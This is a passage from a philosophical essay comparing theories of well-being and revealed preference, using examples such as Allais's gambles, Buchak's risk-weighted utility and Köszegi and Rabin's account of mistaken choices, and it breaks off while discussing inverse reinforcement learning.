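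We can learn the terms this way only if the options vary enough. Dietrich and List imagine a buyer whose only options are a fast, big Hummer, a fast, green Beetle and a big, green hybrid. If speed and size motivate her, she ranks the Beetle above the hybrid, putting speed before size. If size and greenness motivate her, she puts size first, and if greenness and speed motivate her, she puts greenness first. Her preferences among the cars are consistent at any one time, but the weighing relation behind them is cyclic, because it ranks speed above size, size above greenness and greenness above speed.

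The circle would be impossible if the market also had a car for every other combination of these features, including one with none of them. If all three features motivated her, she would have to rank the cars that were only fast, only big and only green in a consistent order. The test of irreducibility similarly requires enough variety among the cars, since we can't vary speed alone if every change in speed also changes size or greenness.

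The available options can also affect which reasons motivate someone. If the buyer considers only the features that distinguish the two cars in front of her, she will choose the Beetle over the hybrid, the hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, add that the motivating properties can include features of the choice situation itself. Norma, who shares her $10 only when the decision is hers, is an example, because one of the properties that motivate her is that she could have chosen a fairer division.

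The theory has a problem with attention if it is used to determine the terms of well-being. Dietrich and List leave open what makes a reason motivating. The agent may only need to be able to distinguish the options it is true of from the others. She may need to understand it vividly, as when a politician who knows that a policy means war finally grasps what war is like. Or the reason may motivate her only while she is paying attention to it. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010), they say that preferences can change when new properties become salient. An advertisement for pensions might draw the employee's attention to her old age for an afternoon. Her preferences might well change during that time, but it is hard to believe that the terms of her well-being would change too.

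People can also have motives that have nothing to do with their own good, or lack motives they should have. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* gives the example of a reckless driver who ignores the danger to himself and others, although it is a good reason to slow down. Dietrich and List call this a normative reason, and their theorems also apply if we replace the reasons that motivate an agent with those that ought to, which gives a ranking she ought to have. To get a ranking by well-being, we could use the features that directly make her life go better or worse. But the theory deliberately leaves open which reasons are normative, so we need another source for the list. We could know everything that motivates the smoker at the kiosk and still not know whether the damage to her lungs is bad for her in itself or only because of the pain and the lost years.

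## Which features affect well-being, and whose well-being counts

Whether the damage to the smoker's lungs is bad for her in itself depends on what well-being consists in. Hedonists count only how her life feels. Desire theorists count whether she gets what she wants. Objective list theorists think that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for her even if she doesn't want them.

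A hedonist and a desire theorist can agree about what is good for someone but disagree about why. Both might say that the pleasure of a cigarette is good for the smoker, the hedonist because it is pleasant and the desire theorist because the smoker wants it. Anyone giving a terminal-value account has to say which of these features needs no further explanation.

### Hedonism

Hedonists hold that only features of experience, such as the experienced utility that Kahneman and his co-authors wanted to measure, directly affect well-being. This view is attractive mainly because it is hard to see how anything could benefit someone who never enjoys it. It implies that scarring in the smoker's lungs would not harm her if it never caused her pain or deprived her of pleasure.

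Bentham measured a pleasure by how intense it is and how long it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with a soul in heaven who can live either a fulfilling human life of 80 years or the life of an oyster, which feels only the faintest pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If the human life has 100 units of pleasure a year, it totals 8,000. An oyster with a hundredth of a unit a year reaches that total after 800,000 years, and by this measure it is better off from then on. Many people say they would take the human life however long the oyster lived.

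John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, so that no amount of an oyster's pleasure is worth as much as reading Shakespeare. Critics usually object that this abandons hedonism, because if a noble pleasure is better than a base one without being more pleasant, then nobility is good in itself. Some hedonists avoid this problem by accepting that a long enough oyster's life would be better than a human's.

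Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is a more serious problem because it applies to any theory on which only experience counts. The machine would give people whatever experiences they like, such as writing a great novel, and they wouldn't know while plugged in that none of it was real. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not only to experience doing them.

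Refusing to plug in to the experience machine doesn't show much by itself, though. A woman might refuse because her children need her, even if she thinks life on the machine would be better for her. Scanlon's *The Status of Well-Being* (1996) avoids this problem with an example of two equally happy people. One has devoted friends, while the other has "friends" who deceive him without his ever finding out. Scanlon thinks the deceived man has the worse life, and that it is worse for him.

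A hedonist can grant that most of us share this judgement and explain why we would share it even if it were false. People who aim directly at pleasure tend not to get it. A chess player who keeps checking whether she is enjoying herself can't become absorbed in the game. If she believes that chess and friendship are worthwhile apart from the pleasure they bring, she will give them her full attention and probably enjoy them more.

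This explanation weakens the judgement as evidence but doesn't refute it. People would probably also believe that pain is bad even if it weren't, because the belief helps them avoid injury, yet few people doubt it for that reason. The hedonist needs some reason to trust our judgements about pain more than those about false friends.

### Desire theories

Someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants on the experience machine, because she only seems to write one. This is one reason to prefer a desire theory. In the simplest version, which Heathwood describes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a person is better off whenever something she wants to happen does happen, even if she doesn't feel satisfied or never finds out. Stronger desires count for more.

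One reason to start from what people want is Railton's claim that whatever is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. Desire theorists can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them. If someone had no interest at all in knowledge, it is at least as plausible that knowledge would not benefit him as that it would.

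One objection is that people want things that are bad for them. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has become allergic to cherries. Harsanyi would consider what the man would want if he knew about the allergy. Heathwood instead counts the man's actual desire for the pie along with his other desires. Suppose the desire for pie has a strength of 6, but eating it makes him ill, which frustrates a desire of strength 5 to feel well and one of strength 4 to go hiking. The total is 6 − 5 − 4 = −3, so eating the pie is bad for him overall, even though it is good for him in itself.

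Desires about things that have nothing to do with one's own life are harder to deal with. Derek Parfit imagines a traveller who meets a stranger on a train. The stranger appears to have a fatal disease, and the traveller strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again. Years later the stranger recovers, but the traveller never hears of it. According to the simple theory, the recovery makes the traveller's own life better, which Parfit finds implausible.

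Mark Overvold's solution was to count only desires for states of affairs that can obtain at a given time only if the person who has the desire exists then. The stranger can recover whether or not the traveller still exists, so the recovery no longer counts. But a football team can also win whether or not a particular fan exists, so Overvold's rule implies that she gains nothing from a victory she has hoped for all season.

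Heathwood suggests that people benefit from getting what they wanted only if they are aware that they have got it. The fan then benefits when she sees the result, and the traveller would benefit from news of the recovery. The usual objection is that this implies a husband's affair would do his wife no harm if she never found out. A defender could reply that she still loses something, because she used to know that he was faithful, as she wanted, and now she only thinks he is. Similarly, the awareness requirement doesn't make the experience machine any more attractive, because the novelist on the machine falsely believes she has written a novel.

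Scanlon would replace desires with rational aims, which are aims that a person has and that are worth pursuing. If someone idly wants a distant star to contain certain elements, its composition makes no difference to how well his life goes. It does make a difference if he is an astronomer who has spent his career on a theory that the star would confirm. The account explains how the astronomer differs from the traveller on the train, who only hoped for a cure, but it doesn't help with the case of the fan. It also brings back a standard that doesn't depend on what people want, because something other than desire has to make an aim worth pursuing.

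### Getting what one wants without choosing it

Desire theories are closer to the choice-based account than hedonism is, because both let a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. But people can get what they want without choosing it, as the fan does when her team wins. They can also choose something and fail to get what they want, as Sam did when she reached for avocado and got wasabi.

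Even a person who knows all the facts can choose against what she wants. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. She prefers the wine in one ordinary sense, but in another she prefers the water, because she ranks it higher once she takes her promise into account.

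Fanciullo traces the two senses of "prefer" to two senses of "desire". We have a genuine desire for something when it attracts us. A behavioural desire is only a disposition to get something, as when people go to the dentist despite loathing the thought of it. Jill has a genuine desire for wine and a behavioural desire for water. Her choice shows what she is disposed to do, but her well-being seems to depend more on what attracts her.

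Parfit's best-known objection to adding up desires shows why the distinction matters. He imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he will always supply but which will give her no pleasure. Suppose the morning desire has a strength of 8 and her wish to be free of the addiction has a strength of 3. On the simple theory, she gains 8 − 3 = 5 units a day, or 1,825 a year, so anyone without a higher-scoring alternative should accept the drug.

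Parfit thought that a desire theorist should look at what people want for their lives as a whole, and hardly anyone wants a life of addiction. But as Heathwood points out, many people never form desires about their whole lives, and animals can't. He suggests counting only desires for things that truly appeal to a person. The drug doesn't appeal to the addict, so on this view her daily doses don't benefit her.

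That seems to be the better answer, but it takes the theory further from the choice-based account, since the addict chooses the drug every morning. Unlike an economist working from the addict's purchase records, a desire theorist who followed Heathwood's suggestion would not rank the future with the drug above the future without it.

### Objective lists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of a young monk against theories that base well-being on what people actually want. He grew up in a monastery and is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no idea what either life would be like, but a life outside might be better for him. An objective list theorist can say this without asking what he would want if he knew more. He might have closer friendships outside or learn more about the world, and on this theory these are good for him whether he wants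 them or not.

Critics object that such lists are arbitrary because they don't explain why knowledge should be included and tidiness shouldn't. Perfectionists reply that the goods on the list are the ones that develop human nature, but they have to explain why reasoning belongs to human nature in the relevant sense and cruelty doesn't. Other theorists include whatever satisfies a basic need. Still others say that friendship and knowledge have nothing in common except that each makes life better in its own way.

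The charge of arbitrariness counts against the other theories too. A hedonist who says that pleasure is good because it is pleasant also has no further explanation to give. The only way to check either theory is to think about particular lives and judge which is better. But a longer list has the extra problem, raised by Sidgwick, of how to weigh its goods against each other.

Railton's idea that a person's good must be able to attract her leads to the other main objection. Suppose a woman's parents make her study philosophy for years, and she learns a great deal she will never care about. If knowledge is on the list of goods, she is better off in that respect, but the benefit seems to have nothing to do with her.

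Some list theorists accept this result. They can still say that her parents were wrong to force her, since something can benefit a person without anyone having the right to impose it on her. They can also put living one's own life on the list, in which case the years of compulsory philosophy also harmed her in one way.

Others adopt a hybrid theory, on which the goods on the list benefit people only if they enjoy or want them. The philosophy student then gets nothing from her learning, and the deceived man gets nothing from his friendships, since he enjoys them but they aren't real. This deals with both cases, but it has an odd implication for a depressed woman who feels nothing for anyone and wants nobody near her. While her depression lasts, the friends who keep visiting do her good only by helping her recover. Many people would think that having such friends is already good for her.

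The list of features that affect well-being might vary between kinds of beings. Most philosophers assume that a single account of well-being fits everyone whose life can go well or badly, a group that would include animals and perhaps AI systems. Some think that children or animals need their own accounts.

In the smoker's case, the three theories mostly agree about what to count. The hedonist counts her breathlessness and the pleasures she will miss by dying early, and the desire theorist counts the plans she won't be able to carry out. Only a list theorist who includes health would say that the damage to her lungs is bad for her in itself.

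### What people need

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that people often want things they don't need, and that small children often don't want the food they need. Some needs depend entirely on a person's goals. An arsonist needs a match, but this gives nobody a reason to hand him one. The philosopher David Wiggins argued that other needs don't depend on goals, because they are for things people must have to avoid harm.

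*To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) sets out one version of Wiggins's analysis of need. On this version, a person needs something if there is at least one realistic future in which she escapes harm, and she has the thing in every such future.

Suppose a man with diabetes has $30 left, which will buy either this week's insulin or a ticket to a football match. He has the insulin in every realistic future in which he comes to no harm, but in at least one of those futures he misses the match. So he needs the insulin and doesn't need the ticket. If he buys the ticket, he reveals a preference for it and gets something he wants, but he leaves a need unmet.

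Wiggins counts only realistic futures, excluding those that are morally unacceptable and those that nobody could realistically expect given how things now stand. If futures in which he robs a pharmacy or a miracle cures him also counted, he wouldn't need to buy insulin.

Wiggins also distinguishes needs by how bad the harm would be, whether going without could be made harmless, and whether something else would do instead. The man's need for insulin is vital because the harm is grave, he can't alter how his body works, and there is no good substitute. If he needs bus fare to get to work, he may be able to borrow a bicycle instead.

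Insulin isn't a terminal value for a diabetic, since he would have no use for it if it didn't keep him well. Whether he is harmed without it depends on what well-being is, so a hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective list theorist could all accept Wiggins's analysis of need and disagree only about what the harm consists in.

The analysis does not easily account for safety precautions. Most drivers who leave off their seat belts get home unhurt, so in many realistic futures a driver has no belt and comes to no harm. Yet most people would say she needs one. Colton therefore extends need to include whatever reduces danger. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash in which the belt would save her 5,000 units of well-being, wearing it is worth an expected 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.5 units to her, even if she never crashes.

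Colton also points out that harm can't simply mean falling below some minimum standard of life. A dying patient needs morphine even though it won't bring her life up to any such standard, because she would be even worse off without it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that whether the smoker needs her cigarettes depends on whether she could rid herself of the desire for them. In his view, a need that comes from a desire she could give up has no special moral weight. If she is unable to give it up, going without would harm her, and her need counts like a sick person's need for medicine. If she is right that she could quit, her need for cigarettes is like the arsonist's need for a match. Her need for healthy lungs is different because it doesn't depend on what she wants.

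In *An Idea we Cannot do Without*, Wiggins (2005) objects that utilitarian theories put needs and desires on the same level. A defender might answer that a first unit of something usually does more good than a tenth, so a sensible calculation will favour people who have nothing. Wiggins replies that the first unit of any benefit tends to do more good, whether people need the benefit or only want it. For example, a first glass of champagne may give more pleasure than a tenth, even though nobody needs champagne.

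But an unmet need doesn't always matter more than a want. James Griffin imagined scholars who can have either an extension to their library or exercise equipment for their health. The equipment would meet a need and the library only a want, but the scholars value the library more, and it would be odd to insist on giving them the equipment. Wiggins's distinctions help to explain why this case differs from the diabetic man's. The scholars can go for a walk instead of using the equipment, but he has no substitute for insulin.

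### Dying for someone else

All these theories are about how well a person's life goes for her, but people also care about other things. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, for example, a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck.

Yudkowsky rejects the claim that the mother acted only for the sake of her own feelings, and explains why it seems tempting. To save her son, she has to imagine him alive, and imagining is a state of her own mind. But she imagines her son being alive, not herself believing that he is. If she cared only about her own state of mind, she would be indifferent between a future in which he lives and one in which he dies but she goes on believing that he lived.

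Suppose, for the sake of the example, that hedonism is true, and that the mother ranks futures by adding 100 to her own well-being whenever her son survives:

| Future | Her well-being | How she ranks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both live | 80 | 180 |
| She lives and he dies, but she believes he lived | 80 | 80 |
| She lives and he dies, and she knows it | 30 | 30 |
| She dies and he lives | 0 | 100 |

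Her well-being is the same in the first two rows, but she ranks them very differently. When the truck is coming, she can choose only between the last two rows, and she chooses the last, which is the worst for her.

Desire theories seem to imply that self-sacrifice is impossible. Overvold argued that an act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed and against the person's interests. But someone who acts voluntarily and knows the facts does what she most wants to do, so a desire theorist seems forced to conclude that the act is best for her.

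Heathwood replies that the conclusion doesn't follow if we add up the desires the mother satisfies over her whole life. Suppose her desire to save her son has a strength of 20, and that if she stayed on the pavement she would satisfy other desires worth 90 over the next 40 years. Saving him gives her 20. Staying put gives her 90 − 20 = 70, because it frustrates her desire to save him. Saving him therefore leaves her 50 units worse off, even though at that moment she wants his survival more than anything else.

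A desire theorist can allow for self-sacrifice, but only if the person's strongest desire at the moment of choice doesn't settle what is best for her. A harder case is someone who hates himself and wants only to be badly off. If he is badly off, his only desire is satisfied, so according to the theory he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so according to the theory he is badly off.

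Aristotle would have denied that the mother sacrifices anything. He thought acting virtuously is part of living well and that a noble act is good for the person who does it. One can admire the mother and still doubt this, especially since she loses 40 years in which she could have done other noble things.

### Giving, sympathy and commitment

Smaller sacrifices are common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article says that giving blood feels like a sacrifice to its author and that going to the dentist doesn't, although both are unpleasant. At the dentist he accepts some pain now to avoid more later, but when he gives blood, someone else benefits.

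In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) criticised economic theories of choice for overlooking such differences between motives. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say his argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Someone who acts from sympathy cares about other people in a way that makes their fortunes affect her own well-being. Someone who acts from commitment does what she thinks is right even though she expects another option to be better for her.

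Suppose two women each give $100 to famine relief, and each would have gained 5 units of well-being by spending the money on herself. The first was so upset by the news that giving brings her 7 units of relief, and she ends up 2 units better off. The second gets only 1 unit of satisfaction and ends up 4 units worse off, but she gives because she thinks people with money to spare ought to help. Both made the same observable choice, so the choice-based account implies that giving was more desirable for each of them. If "desirable" means good for the donor, this is false for the second woman.

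In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) finds two kinds of sympathy in Sen's article. One is only a feeling, while the other moves people to act. A woman who hears about a famine and can do nothing may feel as bad as someone who donates, so other people's troubles can lower her well-being even when she has no choice to make. Her purchases and donations won't reveal this loss.

According to Peacock, sympathy threatens orthodox theory less than commitment does. An economist can account for the upset donor by adding the victims' welfare to the things that affect her own, and still say that she chose what was best for her. Treating the committed donor the same way would be a mistake.

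An observer might be able to tell a donor who is upset by a famine from one who gives on principle by offering each a way to forget the famine. If the upset donor wanted only relief from her distress, she would be as happy to forget as to give. The donor who gives on principle would refuse, because forgetting would not feed anyone. But many people who are upset by a famine would also refuse, because they are upset on the victims' behalf and want them to eat. They give out of both feeling and principle.

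Hausman holds that a preference is a ranking of options, all things considered. On this account, a donor can prefer to give without judging that giving is better for herself. Fanciullo gives the example of someone who prefers to suffer a harm in another person's place. Such a preference needn't be irrational, and satisfying it may leave the person who holds it no better off.

A committed donor is a problem for economists who try to correct people's choices by asking what they would prefer if they were perfectly rational. Making her more rational and better informed might only strengthen her preference for giving, and that preference would still be a poor guide to her own well-being.

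### Desirable for her, or by her lights

The cases of the mother and the committed donor show that "desirable for an agent" can mean two things. A future may be good for the agent, or the agent may rank it highly given everything she cares about. The mother's death is bad for her, but she prefers it to her son's death.

Scanlon makes a similar distinction between a person's well-being and the choiceworthiness of a life, which is whether she has most reason to choose it. He considers a man who gives up a cherished ambition to help his family. The man's new life may have more joy and less stress than the one he gave up, and it may be the life he has most reason to choose, but it may still be worse for him because he will never achieve what he hoped to. Scanlon thinks formal theories of choice are about choiceworthiness, not well-being.

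Yudkowsky's terminal values concern what is desirable by the agent's lights, while the objector on LessWrong tied the term to the agent's own well-being. That definition doesn't suit the charitable donations the thread was about. A donor's own well-being might be almost the same whether she saved 50 strangers or 100, so under it the number of lives saved would hardly count as a terminal value, although it was what both donors cared about.

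A defender of the terminal-value account can take it to be about what is good for the agent or about what she values for its own sake, but has to say which. On the first reading, the features on its list describe her own life, so the account doesn't settle whether she should give to charity. On the second, the list can include the survival of strangers, but the account is no longer about her well-being. The case of the committed donor also stops being a quick objection to the choice-based account, because she chose well by her own values.

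The two senses can lead to different decisions. Suppose a rescuer can pull either the mother or the son out of the road, but not both, and the mother shouts at him to take the boy. If he cared only about what was good for her, he would save her anyway, but if he wanted to bring about what she valued, he would save her son.

Mixing the two senses can also lead a policymaker to count the same benefit twice. Suppose a father can give up 10 units of well-being to bring his daughter 8, and he values each unit of hers 1.5 times as much as one of his own. He values the gift at 1.5 × 8 − 10 = 2, so he makes it. The 2 already includes his daughter's benefit, so a policymaker who adds it to the daughter's 8 counts that benefit twice and records a gain of 10, although their total well-being has fallen by 2.

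## How to tell a mistaken choice from a value

If some of a person's choices are mistakes, her choices are a poor guide to what she values, for herself or for others. Some people would rather save 50 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 100. The two donors on LessWrong disagreed about whether these people value certainty or have a bias.

Suppose a donor makes this choice. Perhaps each further life matters less to her than the one before. If her utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, then:

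50 for certain: √50 ≈ 7.07

Even chance of 100: 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5

Or perhaps every life matters equally to her, but she gives an uncertain outcome less weight than its probability. The hedger suggested something like this, with every probability raised to a power greater than one. If she squares each probability, then:

50 for certain: 1² × 50 = 50

Even chance of 100: 0.5² × 100 = 25

Or her choice may come from a bias. She may care only about how many lives she can expect to save, but feel drawn to a sure thing. In that case, she would change her choice if she thought it over.

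Diminishing value makes sense for money, because people spend their first million on more urgent things than their fifth, but it is odder for strangers' lives. With the square root, the first life adds 1 to the donor's utility and the hundredth adds 10 − √99, or about 0.05, so she cares 20 times as much about the first stranger as about the hundredth. But she might really value lives this way, and we need to see more of her choices to find out.

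### Weighting chances without absurdity

Observing many more choices wouldn't distinguish a donor with diminishing value from one who squares probabilities. Suppose every option offers some probability p of saving N lives and otherwise saves nobody. The first donor ranks these options by p√N and the second by p²N. Since p²N is the square of p√N, both donors always rank the options the same way. For example, both would be indifferent between an even chance of saving 100 lives and saving 25 for certain.

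To tell them apart we need options with more than one good outcome, and squaring each probability separately gives absurd results for those. Compare saving 100 lives for certain with an even gamble between saving 100 and saving 101. The gamble can't turn out worse, but its score is much lower:

100 for certain: 1² × 100 = 100

100 or 101: 0.5² × 100 + 0.5² × 101 = 50.25

The trouble is that the squared probabilities of the gamble add up to only a half. In 1982 John Quiggin avoided it with a rank-dependent theory, which puts the outcomes in order and weights the probability of doing at least as well as each one. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, give a version of the formula. For outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₙ, from worst to best, it is:

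value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as uᵢ, and r is a risk function that turns probabilities into weights. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the gamble between 100 and 101 is worth 100 + 0.5² × 1 = 100.25, which is more than 100, as it should be.

The same rule can also assign a weight to each outcome. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that this weight depends on the probability of the outcome and the probability of getting something strictly better. In the example, 101 lives get a weight of 0.25 and 100 lives get the remaining 0.75. With r(p) = p², a gamble is worth what someone would get on average if she played it twice and kept the worse result.

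The two donors now disagree about some options, such as a choice between saving 70 lives for certain and an even gamble between saving 50 and 100. The donor with diminishing value gambles, because the gamble is worth 0.5 × √50 + 0.5 × √100 ≈ 8.54 and the certain 70 is worth √70 ≈ 8.37. The donor with squared weights takes the certain 70, because she values the gamble at 50 + 0.5² × 50 = 62.5 lives.

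If a donor takes the 70, though, an economist can still attribute her choice to diminishing value by assuming a more sharply curved utility function. To rule out diminishing value, we need a set of choices that no utility function for lives or money can fit.

### Allais's gambles

The economist Maurice Allais published such choices in 1953. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which wins. The four gambles pay these amounts, in millions of dollars:

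| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B because they would rather have a million for certain than run even a 1 per cent risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer C to D. They will probably get nothing either way, so they accept an extra 1 per cent risk for a chance at five million.

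Expected utility can't produce this pattern. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the prizes. If someone prefers A to B, then:

u(1) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.1 × u(5)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives 0.11 × u(1) > 0.01 × u(0) + 0.1 × u(5). If she also prefers C to D, the same steps give the opposite, 0.01 × u(0) + 0.1 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1). In the table, A pays the same as B on tickets 12 to 100, and C pays the same as D, so those tickets shouldn't affect her preference if she obeys independence.

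Squared rank-dependent weights do produce the pattern. Let the utilities of nothing, one million and five million be 0, 1 and 2. Gamble B offers a 99 per cent chance of at least one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901. The full results are:

| Gamble | Expected utility | Value with squared weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
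| C | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities picks B and C, while someone with squared weights picks A and C.

If a person picks A and C, diminishing value for money can't fully explain her choices, but they don't prove that she weights probabilities either. A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to Allais: rejecting expected utility theory, calling the choices irrational, or describing the outcomes differently so that the theory fits the choices.

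The last response is easy to carry out. Someone who gets nothing from B knows she could have had a million for certain, so she may find this outcome much worse than getting nothing from C. If we give getting nothing from B a utility of −10 instead of 0, the expected utility of B falls from 1.09 to 0.99, so she prefers A. The expected utilities of C and D stay the same. Like Norma, she cares about which other options she had. On a terminal-value account, her regret would be one more feature of the world-state, and she would have no special attitude to probability.

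### Is it rational to weight chances?

In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility uses the rank-dependent formula to describe how rational people may choose, not only how people do choose. She thinks someone can reasonably care about "global" properties of an action, such as its worst possible outcome or how its outcomes are spread, as well as about each outcome separately.

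Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, describes the reasoning behind Allais's pattern. The worst outcome of C is the same as the worst outcome of D, so one may as well try for the larger prize. The worst outcome of A is far better than the worst outcome of B, and this outweighs everything else. Many people find this argument sensible even after they have heard the case against it. In an experiment Kenneth MacCrimmon published in 1968, about 40 per cent of subjects made Allais's choices, but 80 per cent picked this reasoning as the more logical of two prepared answers. Their support depended a good deal on the wording, since only 50 per cent picked it when he presented the alternatives more qualitatively.

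Buchak admits that preferences alone don't show why someone has them. In a 2003 study by Adam Oliver, 14 of 38 people showed Allais's pattern in choices about health, and seven of those 14 gave reasons for both choices. Two gave reasons that suggest they weighted the chances, two gave reasons that suggest their sense of what counts as a loss shifted, and three mixed the two. Seven people are too few to show which reason is more common, but the study suggests that people can make the same choices for different reasons.

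The philosopher James Joyce objects that a person's sense of loss may shift between the two choices. Someone offered a million for certain in A may start to think of it as already hers, so that getting nothing from B feels like losing a million. In C and D she has nothing to lose. Joyce and Buchak agree that it is irrational to let the description of a choice change what counts as a loss. If this is why a person prefers A and C, she is making a mistake, even though someone with squared weights would make the same choices.

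Thoma and Weisberg raise a different problem. A million dollars is not a final outcome, because the winner could still fall ill or lose the money, so gamble A is also risky in terms of world-states. Expected utility theory gives the same answer whether we treat the million as one outcome or as a spread of possible lives, but Buchak's theory does not. For example, with squared weights, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. The two lower outcomes together amount to an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth 1/4. But if we replace them with a single outcome of 1/4, the whole gamble is worth only 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9.

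So the theory needs complete descriptions of the outcomes. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives with a standard deviation of 0.2, and used the squared weights, A scored 0.887 and B 0.900, and C still ranked above D. The theory then ranks the options the same way as the expected utility theory it was meant to replace. They could recover Allais's pattern with narrower curves, but only by assuming that people are almost certain a million would leave them better off than they would otherwise have expected to be.

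Buchak answers that the curves shouldn't be symmetrical, because a million mainly makes the worst lives less likely. With lopsided curves and a less steep utility function, she reproduces the pattern under milder assumptions. She also says that people in a thought experiment treat the million as certain because the experimenter asks them to. This is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it also means that people who reason this way about real money may be misapplying it. If so, their choice of A is partly a mistake about how safe a million is.

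### A sure gain that Jacob turns down

Joyce's other objection is that people who weight chances can miss free money. Jacob values every dollar equally and squares probabilities. One bookmaker offers to sell him a bet for 10 cents that has a 30 per cent chance of paying $1. A second bookmaker will buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. If Jacob accepts both offers, he makes 40 cents whatever happens.

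On its own, the first bet is worth 0.3² × $1 = 9 cents to him, so he refuses it. If he sells such a bet without owning one, he has a 70 per cent chance of losing nothing and otherwise loses $1. He values this at −$1 + 0.7² × $1 = −$0.51, so he won't sell for less than 51 cents and refuses the second offer too. An expected-utility maximiser would value the bet at 30 cents either way and accept both offers.

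Buchak replies that Jacob shouldn't consider the bets one at a time. If he knows both offers are coming, he will see that accepting both is the best plan and will buy the first bet. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he misses the 40 cents through ignorance, not bad reasoning. I think this answers the charge of irrationality, but it makes Jacob's choices harder to interpret. The price he will pay for a bet depends on what he already owns and what he expects to be offered later, and an observer may not know either.

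It also undermines an obvious test for bias. Suppose the donor who likes certainty faces the same choice 100 times, between saving 50 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 120. She takes the 50 each time and saves 5,000 people. Someone then points out that gambling every time would have saved 6,000 on average, with about a 96 per cent chance of saving more than 5,000. She is dismayed and switches to the gambles. A donor with squared weights would also switch, because she values all 100 gambles taken together at about 5,660 lives, so the switch doesn't show that her love of certainty was a bias. Her only mistake may have been to consider the choices separately.

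### The gambler's fallacy

In some cases it is much easier to show that a choice is a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), describe a woman who bets on a fair coin. Her choices depend on the last three flips:

| She has just seen | She takes | She turns down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
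| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |

If she hasn't seen any flips, she prefers the bets in the right-hand column. All four bets give her an even chance of $120, but otherwise the right-hand bets pay $90 and the ones she takes pay only $85. Neither diminishing value nor rank-dependent weights can explain why she would accept the smaller amount. The natural explanation is that she commits the gambler's fallacy and thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads.

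This explanation assumes that her liking for money doesn't depend on how the coin lands, which her bets don't test. Without that assumption, we could say that she knows the coin is fair but enjoys betting on tails after three heads and on heads after three tails. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a model of a perfectly rational person with such tastes can reproduce all her bets. They think the fallacy is the better theory because we can use it to predict what she will do in new situations, while we would have to make up the odd tastes separately for each one.

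After three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she thinks tails is likely, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the case she expects. Once we accept that she makes this mistake, we can infer that she likes oranges better than apples, even though her bet is as likely to leave her with apples.

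In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Köszegi and Rabin turn this into a general method. An economist makes a minimal assumption about preferences that lets her infer people's beliefs from their bets, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, she looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains behaviour elsewhere. The method uses mistaken choices as evidence rather than just discarding them.

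Someone who wrongly predicts her own choice has made a mistake, but the wrong prediction doesn't always show what the mistake was or which choice to respect. Köszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who predicts, and hopes, that she will give birth without anaesthetics, and then asks for them during labour. Her later choice is better for her if she couldn't imagine how bad the pain would be, but her earlier choice is better if she lacked the self-control to do what she still thought best.

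The donor's case is harder still, because she may have no false belief. She knows that the chance of saving 100 lives is 50 per cent and would bet accordingly. If her choice is a mistake, the mistake lies in how she gets from her values and beliefs to a decision.

### Values and decision procedures

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann studied this step in general terms in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They looked at inverse reinforcement learning, which uses computer programs to try to infer what people want from what they do. They separate a person into a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill and biases. A planner and reward function fit her if together they produce what she actually does.

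Many pairs fit the donor who takes the certain 50 lives, including these:

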